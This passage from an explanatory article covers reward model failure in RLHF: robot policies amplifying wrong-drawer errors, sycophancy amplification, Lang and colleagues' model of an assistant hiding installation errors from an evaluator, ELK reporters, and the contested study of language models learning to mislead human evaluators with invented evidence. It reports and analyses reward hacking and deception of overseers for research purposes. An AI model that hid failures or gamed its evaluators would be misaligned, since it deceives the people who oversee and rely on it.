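But these comparisons came from the dataset rather than the trained policy, so they measure the error on D, while overoptimization depends on the error on π. Policies trained with R2M moved further from the starting model than ordinary ones did and still won more often, which the researchers took as a sign that the reward model had become harder to exploit. A reward model that was better everywhere would produce the same result. To show that tracking the policy made the difference, one would want to compare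 both reward models' scores with correct judgments of the policy's outputs as training went on.

### When the labels themselves are wrong

In the clearest successes so far, the labels came from a game's score or a gold model, which also judged the outcome. The labels were therefore correct by definition, apart from any random errors. In the earlier notation, fresh labels reduce r̂ − h, the reward model's error about the evaluator, but not h − r*, the evaluator's own error. These experiments couldn't have shown a reduction in h − r* because they set it to zero.

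Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on human labels, which are a harder test than synthetic ones. With synthetic labels, they wrote, an agent can perform poorly because the reward model doesn't fit the labels or because the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. With human labels, the evaluator may also make mistakes or want something different from what the game rewards. In most games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on synthetic ones. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, although people kept labelling throughout training.

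This was partly because the evaluators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They may have hoped to encourage exploration, but they created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating a fruitless movement because the movement itself earned reward. More labels of the same kind would have taught the reward model this preference more accurately. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem in the game Q*bert, where their agent never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

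In Montezuma's Revenge, the evaluators also penalised the character's death, although dying doesn't lower the game's score. That is an error if the designers wanted only a high score, but designers who wanted an agent that plays carefully might consider the score the faulty measure.

More labels alone might not have fixed the robot hand. If the evaluators couldn't tell hovering from grasping, they would have repeated the mistake in each new round, and an ensemble trained on their labels would have learned it too. OpenAI instead added white lines, which changed what the evaluators could see.

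## Reward errors that exist before the policy changes

A reward model can fail even if training leads the policy to no new kinds of behaviour. The starting policy may occasionally make a mistake that the reward model scores too high, and training then makes that mistake common. The usual descriptions of reward model failure don't fit this case well, because the policy hasn't moved to unfamiliar behaviour or had to search for a loophole.

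The most detailed evidence comes from *CRITICHACK*, a preprint from October 2026. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained robot policies on reward models that judge camera images, and used the simulator's records to see what the robots had actually done.

### The wrong drawer

In the main task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt was a "wrong-object failure" if the upper drawer moved more than 20 mm further out. In most of the other failures, the arm made little progress on anything.

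The researchers used two reward models, both pretrained vision-language models that their developers had fine-tuned to judge videos of robots. Robometer, from the paper of the same name (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), takes an instruction and eight frames of an attempt and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. RoboReward-8B, from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), grades an attempt from 1 to 5. The researchers kept both models frozen throughout.

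The starting policy had learned only by imitating demonstrations, so no learned reward had shaped it. It then made 5,040 attempts in each training run. As a control, the reward in some runs was how far the middle drawer had opened, as measured by the simulator. The table shows the change in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts. Before training, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time.

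| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure is within the margin of error of zero. All five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. The control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and amount of training, so the reward must have caused the difference.

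Success rose along with the reward model's score here, so a plot of success over training would show no overoptimization. Only a count of failures by type shows the damage.

The effect carried over to a physical arm, a Franka Research 3, working with a full-size copy of the cabinet. The researchers ran 120 trials each for the starting policy, the Robometer policies and the control policies, with no further training on the robot. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2%, and the control policies in 10.0%. The 95% interval for the difference between the Robometer and control policies is about 4 to 25 percentage points, so it is fairly clear that the Robometer policies made this error more often, but uncertain how much more often. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the control reward.

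### How a mistake can grow under a reward that ranks success higher

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures, which made up 69% of attempts. Because wrong-object failures scored well above the overall average, training on these scores could reinforce them along with successes.

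The closed form for the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by exp(score/β). Adding this up over all the attempts with the same outcome gives, when β is large and the push is weak,

change in an outcome's share ≈ (1/β) × its starting share × (its average score − the overall average score)

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it competes with, even if another outcome scores higher. The next table applies the full formula to the drawer task, simplified so that every attempt gets the average score for its outcome.

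| β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

At first, successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, replacing low-scoring failures. The small advantage of 0.64 over 0.61 starts to matter only when the low-scoring failures are nearly gone. Actual training stopped long before that, at a point closest to the row for β = 0.5.

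Luo and colleagues did this calculation more carefully by reweighting the 512 individual attempts. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, success rose by an average of 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2. The direction was right, but the method can only redistribute behaviour that the starting policy already produced, and fine-tuning also creates new behaviour.

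One can also compare each test situation before and after training. Across five Robometer runs from a second starting policy, 302 low-scoring failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. This policy had already had some training on both reward models, so its results are weaker evidence about errors that exist before any optimization.

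Robometer scored this policy's wrong-object failures highest of all, at 0.70 on average against 0.63 for successes, so there is no reason to expect stronger optimization ever to favour success. The researchers tested this in a restricted set-up in which training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. This drop in successes is the familiar falling gold curve and follows from the same formula.

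Optimizing more gently doesn't help much. In the runs from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had already risen by the first checkpoint and kept rising with KL distance. They were up 0.7 points at 0.46 nats per decision and 3.8 points at 2.15 nats.

The same condition occurs in language models. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied prompts in which the user states a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Best-of-n sampling then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the formula predicts. The size of the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting policy's rate of agreement, so there is no shift if the starting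 policy never agrees with the false belief.

### Why the reward model looked accurate

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score does no better than chance.

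Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks respectable. For successes against wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539. The overall figure is just an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common each one is. Of the 424 failures, 352 were the low-scoring kind, where the AUROC was 0.914, and 72 were wrong-object failures:

(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

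The low-scoring failures pull down the average score, which makes it easier for a wrong-object failure to score above it. They also make the reward model look better than it is at telling wrong-object failures from successes.

Lee and colleagues had argued that a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts is a good guide to how well it will work in training. In three simulated tasks, they found a correlation of 0.83 between that accuracy and the resulting policy's success. The drawer results are consistent with this, since success rose. But a policy can have a high success rate and still fail in one particular way more often than before, which neither the reward model's accuracy nor the policy's success rate would show.

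Luo and colleagues used Robometer to rescore stored videos from the drawer task, changing only the instruction. With "pick up the cup", the average score for attempts that had opened the middle drawer fell to 0.012, so the model does distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup. With "open the top drawer", however, those same attempts averaged 0.747, higher than the 0.602 average for wrong-object failures, in which the arm had opened the top drawer. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin, 4.91 against 4.83 on its five-point scale. Both models had learned to match the kind of action in the instruction but not the specific drawer.

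### Predicting the failure before training

The rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, so the researchers could test it in advance. They did so on a task where the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of almost the same red nearby. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position.

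Robometer gave the following average scores to its stacks:

| Cube stacked | From the first position | From the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

In either position, the target scores slightly higher than the decoy would. But the policy was choosing between the two positions. With the target in the first position and the decoy in the second, the target scored 0.55 and the decoy 0.67, so training should favour the decoy. With the cubes swapped, the target scored 0.73 and the decoy 0.52, so training should favour the target.

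Both predictions held. In the first arrangement, training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. After the swap, training on Robometer cut them from 18% to zero. A third arrangement kept the target in the first position but alternated the near-red decoy with a blue one, which Robometer scored much lower. The researchers predicted that the policy would learn to prefer the target's position overall. Wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

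The rule takes some judgment to apply. In the swapped arrangement, decoy stacks still scored well above the average of all attempts (0.52 against 0.34), so the version of the rule used for the drawers would have predicted the wrong result. The decoys had to be compared with target stacks instead, because the policy would give those up by choosing the other position. The researchers chose this comparison before training, so they didn't fit it to the outcome, but someone who misunderstood how the policy makes its choices could easily compare the wrong things. The rule predicted the result correctly in all nine studies on the two tasks, and seven of those predictions were made before training.

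### Putting the other objects back

To repair the reward, the researchers changed the frames they gave the reward model, Robometer, but not the model itself. After each attempt, they took the recorded simulator state, moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. If the arm had opened an upper drawer that the instruction didn't name, the new frames showed the arm beside a cabinet with that drawer still closed.

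This cut the average score of the starting policy's wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and barely changed the average score of its successes (0.64 to 0.61). Training on the new scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-object failure rate by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had favoured the decoy, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

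In a control run, the researchers rendered the frames again without moving anything back, and the wrong-object failures returned on both tasks. The undeserved score therefore came from the visible movement of an object that the instruction hadn't named. A cruder rule, which gave zero reward whenever such an object moved more than a millimetre, failed on the drawer task because nearly all successful attempts also nudged another drawer. Successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

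The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects that each instruction names. The list supplies the information that the reward model failed to extract from the instruction, so the reward model itself learns nothing from the repair. Because the method depends on a simulator, it can't directly score a real robot's attempts.

These results come from one preprint and two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. The researchers chose tasks where the mistake was easy to make. In one, an upper drawer was left partly open, and in the other, the stacking policy had been trained on as many demonstrations of the wrong cube as of the right one. This makes the mechanism easy to study but gives little idea how often it occurs elsewhere. The starting policies were also weak, whereas a policy that already succeeded nine times in ten would have few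 low-scoring failures left to convert. If 5% of its attempts were wrong-object failures and 5% were other failures, and the average score for each outcome stayed the same, the overall average would be about 0.62. Wrong-object failures, at 0.61, would then score below average and start to become less common.

### Amplified and newly discovered errors

The drawer and stacking failures are amplified errors, meaning that the starting policy already makes the mistake often enough to show up in an ordinary sample and the reward model already overrates it. A newly discovered error involves behaviour that is practically absent at first and appears only during training. Tien and colleagues' reaching robot, which learned to spin faster than anything in the recordings, is closer to this kind. The robot hand probably is too, if its training began from a random policy.

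Before training, sorting a few hundred of the starting policy's attempts by outcome and scoring them is enough to find an error that training would amplify. The same check would usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, because 512 attempts would have a 95% chance of not including it.

Fixing known errors may not prevent new ones. In an experiment from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers collected examples of a language model exploiting a reward model, turned them into about 15,000 new comparisons, and added these to the original 30,000 or so. The retrained reward model was about as accurate on the test set as the old one. When they trained a policy on it, a separate benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits differed from those in the first run.

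*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives a theoretical reason to look for amplified errors first. It proves, for a simplified form of training, that reward errors on outputs the initial policy rarely produces have a negligible effect. But a neural network may reach a rare behaviour in stages. For example, an arm may first learn to move a little faster, then faster again. Reward hacking also needn't be common at the start. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites work by Khalifa and colleagues in which demonstrations with about 1% reward hacking were enough to prime a model to hack in later reinforcement learning.

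In practice, it can be hard to tell whether training created an error or amplified one that already existed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that training actively creates new failures. Part of its evidence is that hacking was more common among samples whose reward rose with training than among samples in general. But an amplified error could produce the same pattern. The 189 attempts that changed from low-scoring failures to wrong-object failures would each look new when compared one by one, even though the starting policy was already opening the wrong drawer in other attempts. Telling the two apart requires many attempts from the starting policy to measure how often it makes the mistake.

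### Is this still misgeneralization?

The earlier definition requires correct labels, low error on the labelled data and high error on the trained policy's behaviour. The last condition clearly holds for the drawer. Whether the other two hold depends on the reward models' training data.

Robometer's training data contains over a million recordings from people and 21 types of robot. To teach the model to follow instructions, Liang and colleagues paired recordings of different tasks, gave the instruction for one of them, and labeled the other recording as showing no progress on that instruction. The labels are correct, but two recordings from such a varied collection usually differ in the action, the scene or both, so a model could get nearly all of them right without learning to tell one drawer from another. This is another case of underspecification, and it is consistent with the results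 of the test with changed instructions. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

RoboReward-8B complicates the explanation because its training data already contained similar examples. Lee and colleagues kept a video fixed and had language models write instructions that the robot in it had failed or only partly fulfilled. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, one such instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf. Liang and colleagues still found that RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, and Luo and colleagues later found the same weakness in Robometer. Perhaps few of the generated instructions differed from the original only by naming a similar object. Some of the generated labels may also have been wrong, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, or the network's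 image encoder, which they left frozen, may not have captured the difference between the objects. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

If the labels were mostly right, the drawer failure can reasonably be called misgeneralization. The cabinet and the policy's attempts were new to the reward model from the first attempt, so policy-induced shift can't explain the error. Reducing the KL distance from the initial policy can't remove the error, because it is already there at a distance of zero.

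Labelling behaviour similar to the policy's own helps. The researchers trained a small classifier on just 384 labelled attempts at the drawer task to recognise success. Training the second policy further on the classifier's output raised success by 15.8 points, while wrong-object failures stayed roughly the same.

Those labels came from the simulator, but a person watching the video could also have seen which drawer had opened. So in the earlier notation, the drawer error belongs to r̂ − h, the reward model's error about the evaluator. An amplified error can also start with the evaluator. Shapira and colleagues attribute the sycophancy they studied to people's preference for answers that agree with the user, which a reward model can learn without error.

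## When the human evaluator is the one who is wrong

Even if a reward model perfectly predicts its evaluators' judgments of every output a policy might produce, it can still reward bad work, because the evaluators can be wrong. In the earlier notation, r̂ = h but h ≠ r*.

When evaluators are wrong, a reward model that predicts their choices more accurately can produce a worse policy. Suppose evaluators overrate confident wrong answers by two points on every subject, but have labelled only answers about history. One reward model learns the general preference, so it also overrates confident wrong answers about medicine by two points. Another learns a pattern specific to the history answers and overrates the medical ones by only half a point. The first model generalizes better and would score higher on any test based on the evaluators' choices, but the second would do less damage if used to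 train a medical chatbot.

The first model therefore generalized correctly from mistaken labels, so "misgeneralization" is the wrong word for its error. Testing may not expose the problem. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually judge a reward model by the policy it produces, and judge that policy by human approval, which is also the source of the training labels. A mistake in the labels is likely to recur in the test.

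### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues give a formal treatment in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Their evaluator shares the designers' values and would score every attempt correctly after seeing all of it. But the evaluator sees only an observation o(x), such as a log file or a camera image, and has to guess the rest. Let B(x′ | o) be the probability the evaluator gives to x′ being what really happened, having seen o. The evaluator's judgment is then an average over the possibilities:

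h(x) = Σ B(x′ | o(x)) · r*(x′), summed over every x′

The evaluator compares attempts using the Bradley–Terry rule, with these averages in place of the true values. Two attempts that produce the same observation get the same judgment, however different they are. If a given attempt always produces the same observation, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns h, up to a constant.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. Installing the driver earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the CUDA installer with a setting that discards error messages. Hiding a failure this way subtracts one more point, because people dislike concealed failures. The evaluator reads only the log. If only the driver installation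 appears there, either the assistant stopped after the driver or the CUDA installation failed and its error messages were discarded.

Suppose the installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a driver-only log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, so the evaluator values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The evaluator correctly values an openly logged failure at −4. Hiding the error therefore makes the outcome look two points better while making it one point worse.

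The next table gives the average values for this case and for one in which the installation rarely works and the evaluator is much more suspicious.

| After the driver, the assistant | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
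| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value. In the first case, that policy hides errors, although logging them has a higher true value. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In the second case, the best choice is to stop, but the suspicious evaluator takes a driver-only log as a sign of a concealed failure. RLHF instead selects a policy that attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten, because the resulting log proves that the assistant concealed nothing. They call this overjustification and compare it to a PhD student who spends a weekly meeting documenting last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

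In the first case, more suspicion fixes the problem: RLHF stops favoring hidden errors once the evaluator thinks a driver-only log conceals a failure more than five times in six. But when the installation succeeds sometimes, though less than a third of the time, no amount of suspicion leads RLHF to select the policy that stops. When an attempt with hidden errors fails, it looks exactly like stopping, and when it succeeds, it looks much better, so the attempt always appears to be the better choice.

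#### Why one of the two failures must occur

The general definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, here the truly best policy. Overestimation is the amount by which h(x) exceeds r*(x), or zero if it doesn't. Underestimation is defined the same way with h(x) and r*(x) swapped.

- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better than the reference, and its average overestimation is higher.
- Overjustification: the policy is truly worse than the reference, and its average underestimation is lower.

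Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking policy isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't best-looking, the best-looking one must show at least one of these failures. The argument is short. For any policy,

average apparent value = average true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that looks best to the evaluator has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the truly best policy.

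Here, "deceptive" means only that the policy's rewarded behaviour systematically leaves the evaluator with false beliefs, because these definitions don't refer to what the policy represents or intends.

Under this model, a robot hand could also learn to hover even if hovering never scored higher than a successful grasp. Suppose evaluators think there is a 70% chance that a hand covering the ball has grasped it, and that a grasp is worth 1. They would score a real grasp and a hover at 0.7 each. But if half of the hand's attempts to grasp visibly knock the ball away, those attempts score only 0.35 on average, while hovering reliably scores 0.7.

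### When the true reward can still be recovered

The errors in these examples come partly from the learning algorithm, which treats the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Given B, the algorithm might be able to infer the true values from those choices.

Whether this works depends on which attempts look alike. The evaluator's choices can be used to infer only one average value for each possible observation, so they can't distinguish two sets of true values with the same averages. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. Both outcomes are worth 11, but if the evaluator considers them equally likely, the choices show only that they average 11. Values of −89 for success without hiding errors and 111 for success while hiding them would fit equally well, and a policy trained on those values would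 always hide errors.

Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty "ambiguity". The evaluator's choices determine the total value of every attempt, up to a constant, if and only if the ambiguity is zero. This can happen even if some attempts look alike to the evaluator, because the total is a sum of rewards for separate steps, and the same steps appear in other attempts that the evaluator can identify.

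In their second example, the assistant installs Python and then perhaps NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy is worth 5 points, but a successful installation leaves no trace in the log. An evaluator who sees only Python in the log and thinks there is a 90% chance that NumPy was also installed will value that log at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points more than just stopping. The other logs contain enough information to work out what stopping is worth, so the algorithm can divide 4.5 by 0.9 to recover NumPy's value of 5 points.

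In tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, while an algorithm that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, since their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values.

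This is a proof of concept with seven possible states in each task. Real evaluators differ in what they believe, and nobody could write down the probability a person assigns to every possible explanation of a log with thousands of lines. The researchers suggest instead modelling people's expectations about the few features that affect the reward.

### Why labels don't separate truth from belief

Training on human labels doesn't guarantee that even a very capable network will learn the truth, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The more ambitious hope that it will rests on two reasons. The network may have better information than its evaluators, and "is the hand holding the ball?" seems a more natural thing to learn than "would a person looking at this picture think so?"

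In one thought experiment, a network is trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm uses its predictions to look for actions whose results look good. Some of those actions would make things look good by tampering with the cameras. To predict the images correctly, the network may need to represent the tampering internally, even though the images don't show it. The problem is how to get that information out of the network.

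An obvious method is to train a second network, a reporter, to answer questions using the first network's internal state. Take a vault with a diamond in it. People watch videos of the vault, note whether the diamond is still there, and train the reporter to match their answers. Two very different reporters could do well:

- One translates what the predicting network represents about the diamond into a yes or no.
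- The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

If people label only videos that they judge correctly, both reporters answer every training question correctly. But if a thief has taken the diamond and left a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the second answers that it is still there.

Including such videos in the training data makes matters worse if the labellers are fooled too. Suppose they label 10,000 videos and a photograph fools them in ten. The truthful reporter disagrees with ten labels, while the reporter that predicts the labellers' beliefs disagrees with none, so training favours the second. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that labels without mistakes don't favour either reporter. The spoon-feeding robot's correct labels similarly fit two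 different rewards.

So any preference for the truth has to come from somewhere else, such as the network's tendency to learn simple rules. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest to find solutions, discusses a proposal to reward answers that are harder to predict or that respond more to changes in the predicting network's internal state. The rationale is that a reporter that answers from the video alone would ignore much of that state. But a reporter could instead use the internal state as a source of random numbers. It would randomly pick a situation that a person would consider possible given the video and answer as if that situation were real, so its answers would vary a great deal without being any more truthful.

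The counterexample shows that training could produce such a reporter, not that it usually would. That was enough for the Center, which wants methods that work in the worst case, as it explained in *ARC's first technical report*. A reward model might well learn the truth in many ordinary cases, especially if the evaluators' mistakes follow no simple pattern, but agreement with the evaluators' labels can't show that it has.

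### An experiment with real evaluators

Detecting evaluator error requires the training score, people's judgments, and an independent record of what is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) collected all three in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

The researchers tested models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. For the reading task, the researchers tried a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded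 passing a problem's two easiest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. RLHF barely changed the model's accuracy in any of the three set-ups, but evaluators approved its outputs more often. The table shows how often they called an answer correct on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

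| Task and training reward | Rise in overall approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were still trying after RLHF. They used their full three minutes on the reading task, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The starting model's false arguments were often inconsistent, and sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the false arguments were more consistent and used invented evidence that people found more convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and even wrong ones could pass every test the evaluators wrote. Training on actual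 correctness instead improved accuracy, and wrong answers then misled people far less often.

This looks like strong evidence of evaluator error, because the training score and human approval both rose while the answers became no more accurate. If the only problem had been that the reward model mispredicted the evaluators' judgments, the evaluators should have rejected the new answers.

#### The dispute over the reading task

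The reading results are weaker than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that neither reward model received the story. Each scored an argument about the story using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of the story. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of questions could not be answered from that excerpt. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

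Under those conditions, the policy could hardly learn to be right, and arguing more persuasively was one of the few ways left to raise its score. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general reward model run with full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. The training score rose again, but this time accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall. Missing information therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the changes to the model and prompting may also have mattered.

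The original authors defended their design in a reply printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that many companies also have to truncate long inputs, and said they had withheld the passage to imitate people without time to check a long document. This is reasonable to study, but their paper had presented its training as a standard pipeline and hadn't mentioned either restriction.

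The human evaluators in the reading experiment could consult the passage, but the reward model never received it, so it couldn't have predicted their judgments perfectly. The experiment therefore combined evaluator error with a reward model that lacked necessary information. Its figures for false approval still describe how those evaluators judged those answers, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. But the experiment no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

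The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too, but the critics wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and question only how strong that incentive is in standard training.

### Feedback, reward model and policy

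Casper and colleagues' survey of RLHF groups problems by the stage at which they arise. Problems with feedback include careless, biased or poorly informed evaluators. Problems with the reward model can arise even when the feedback is good, and problems with the policy can arise even when the reward model accurately reflects human evaluations. A further group covers training the reward model and the policy together. Feedback problems correspond roughly to h − r*, reward model problems to r̂ − h, and policy problems to failures that remain when both differences are zero, such as the coin agent's.

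They place the robot hand in the first group, under partial observability, and misgeneralization from correct labels in the second. If they are right about the hand, partial observability and misgeneralization from correct labels can't both explain the same score for hovering.

Casper and colleagues also separate "tractable" problems, which better methods could solve within RLHF, from "fundamental" ones, which would require a different approach. They class partial observability as tractable, which fits the failure that OpenAI fixed by drawing white lines to help evaluators judge depth. But they class a closely related problem, that people can be misled, as fundamental. An evaluator with too little time to read a document is in much the same position as one who can't see it, and they acknowledge that the line between tractable and fundamental is soft.

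The stages also overlap. The survey lists reward hacking as a problem with the reward model, but one of the causes it gives is the gap between what people approve of and what benefits them, which is a problem with the feedback.

Some feedback problems come from the form of the question. In one of the survey's examples, option A is always worth 1. Option B is worth 10, but evaluators notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. They choose A in 60% of comparisons, so a reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores A higher. If the same people had given numerical ratings, B would have averaged 4 and A would have averaged 1.

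### Was the evaluator wrong or badly equipped?

Calling the hand's evaluators wrong may seem unfair, because they judged the images they had and the designers chose the camera. In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator has the right values and may also reason perfectly from the available evidence.

That describes the person fairly, but the label is still false, and the reward model learns from the label. The difference h − r* can be large even if nobody was careless.

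An evaluator who is right on average can still cause the failure. Suppose the hand is holding the ball in 70% of the clips where it covers the ball and only hovering in the rest, and the evaluators rate each of these clips 0.7. If a grasp is worth 1 and a hover 0, they overrate every hover by 0.7 and underrate every grasp by 0.3, and the errors cancel out (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.7 × 0.3). If training then makes the hand hover every time, the same rating is too high by 0.7 on average. Policy-induced shift can therefore make an evaluator less accurate, just as it can a reward model.

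Lang and colleagues show that this gap would disappear for a perfect reasoner who knew exactly which policy had produced the clips, but they call that case unrealistic. Even that knowledge wouldn't solve the problem with the hand, because hovering and real grasps look the same. Evaluators who learned that most clips showed hovering would also lower their scores for real grasps. The objection is most useful in cases like this, where the evidence can't distinguish two outcomes. Replacing the evaluators or training them harder won't help, because they need a better view, such as one from a second camera.

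Designers also choose how much checking to pay for. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that evaluators can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced only by checking, an expensive step that people collecting preference labels usually skip. As a compromise, Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap judgments based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information.

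Evaluators don't always catch errors even when they have enough time and information. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checked a model's summaries against the original passages with no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors.

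## What it means for a policy to game a reward model

OpenAI's 2017 post gave the hovering hand as an example of policies that trick the evaluators. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites the same post but describes the hand as tricking the reward model. Words like "trick" and "game" can mean two things here. In the thin sense, a policy games a scorer if it scores high without achieving the intended outcome, whatever produced the behaviour. In the directed sense, the policy must also represent what the scorer rewards and aim at that.

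If OpenAI's description is right, the hand gamed its reward in the thin sense. To show that it did so in the directed sense, we would need more evidence about what the policy represented or how it would have responded to a different scorer.

### A formal version of the thin sense

Skalse and colleagues proposed what they call the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J(π, r) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the reward function r. The learned reward r̂ and the true reward r* are "hackable", relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

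J(π′, r̂) > J(π, r̂) and J(π′, r*) < J(π, r*)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and lowers the true reward. If no switch between two policies in the set does this, the pair of rewards is unhackable.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is the number of clean rooms, but the robot's score might not count every room.

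| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Score if only the attic counts | Score if the attic and bedroom count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

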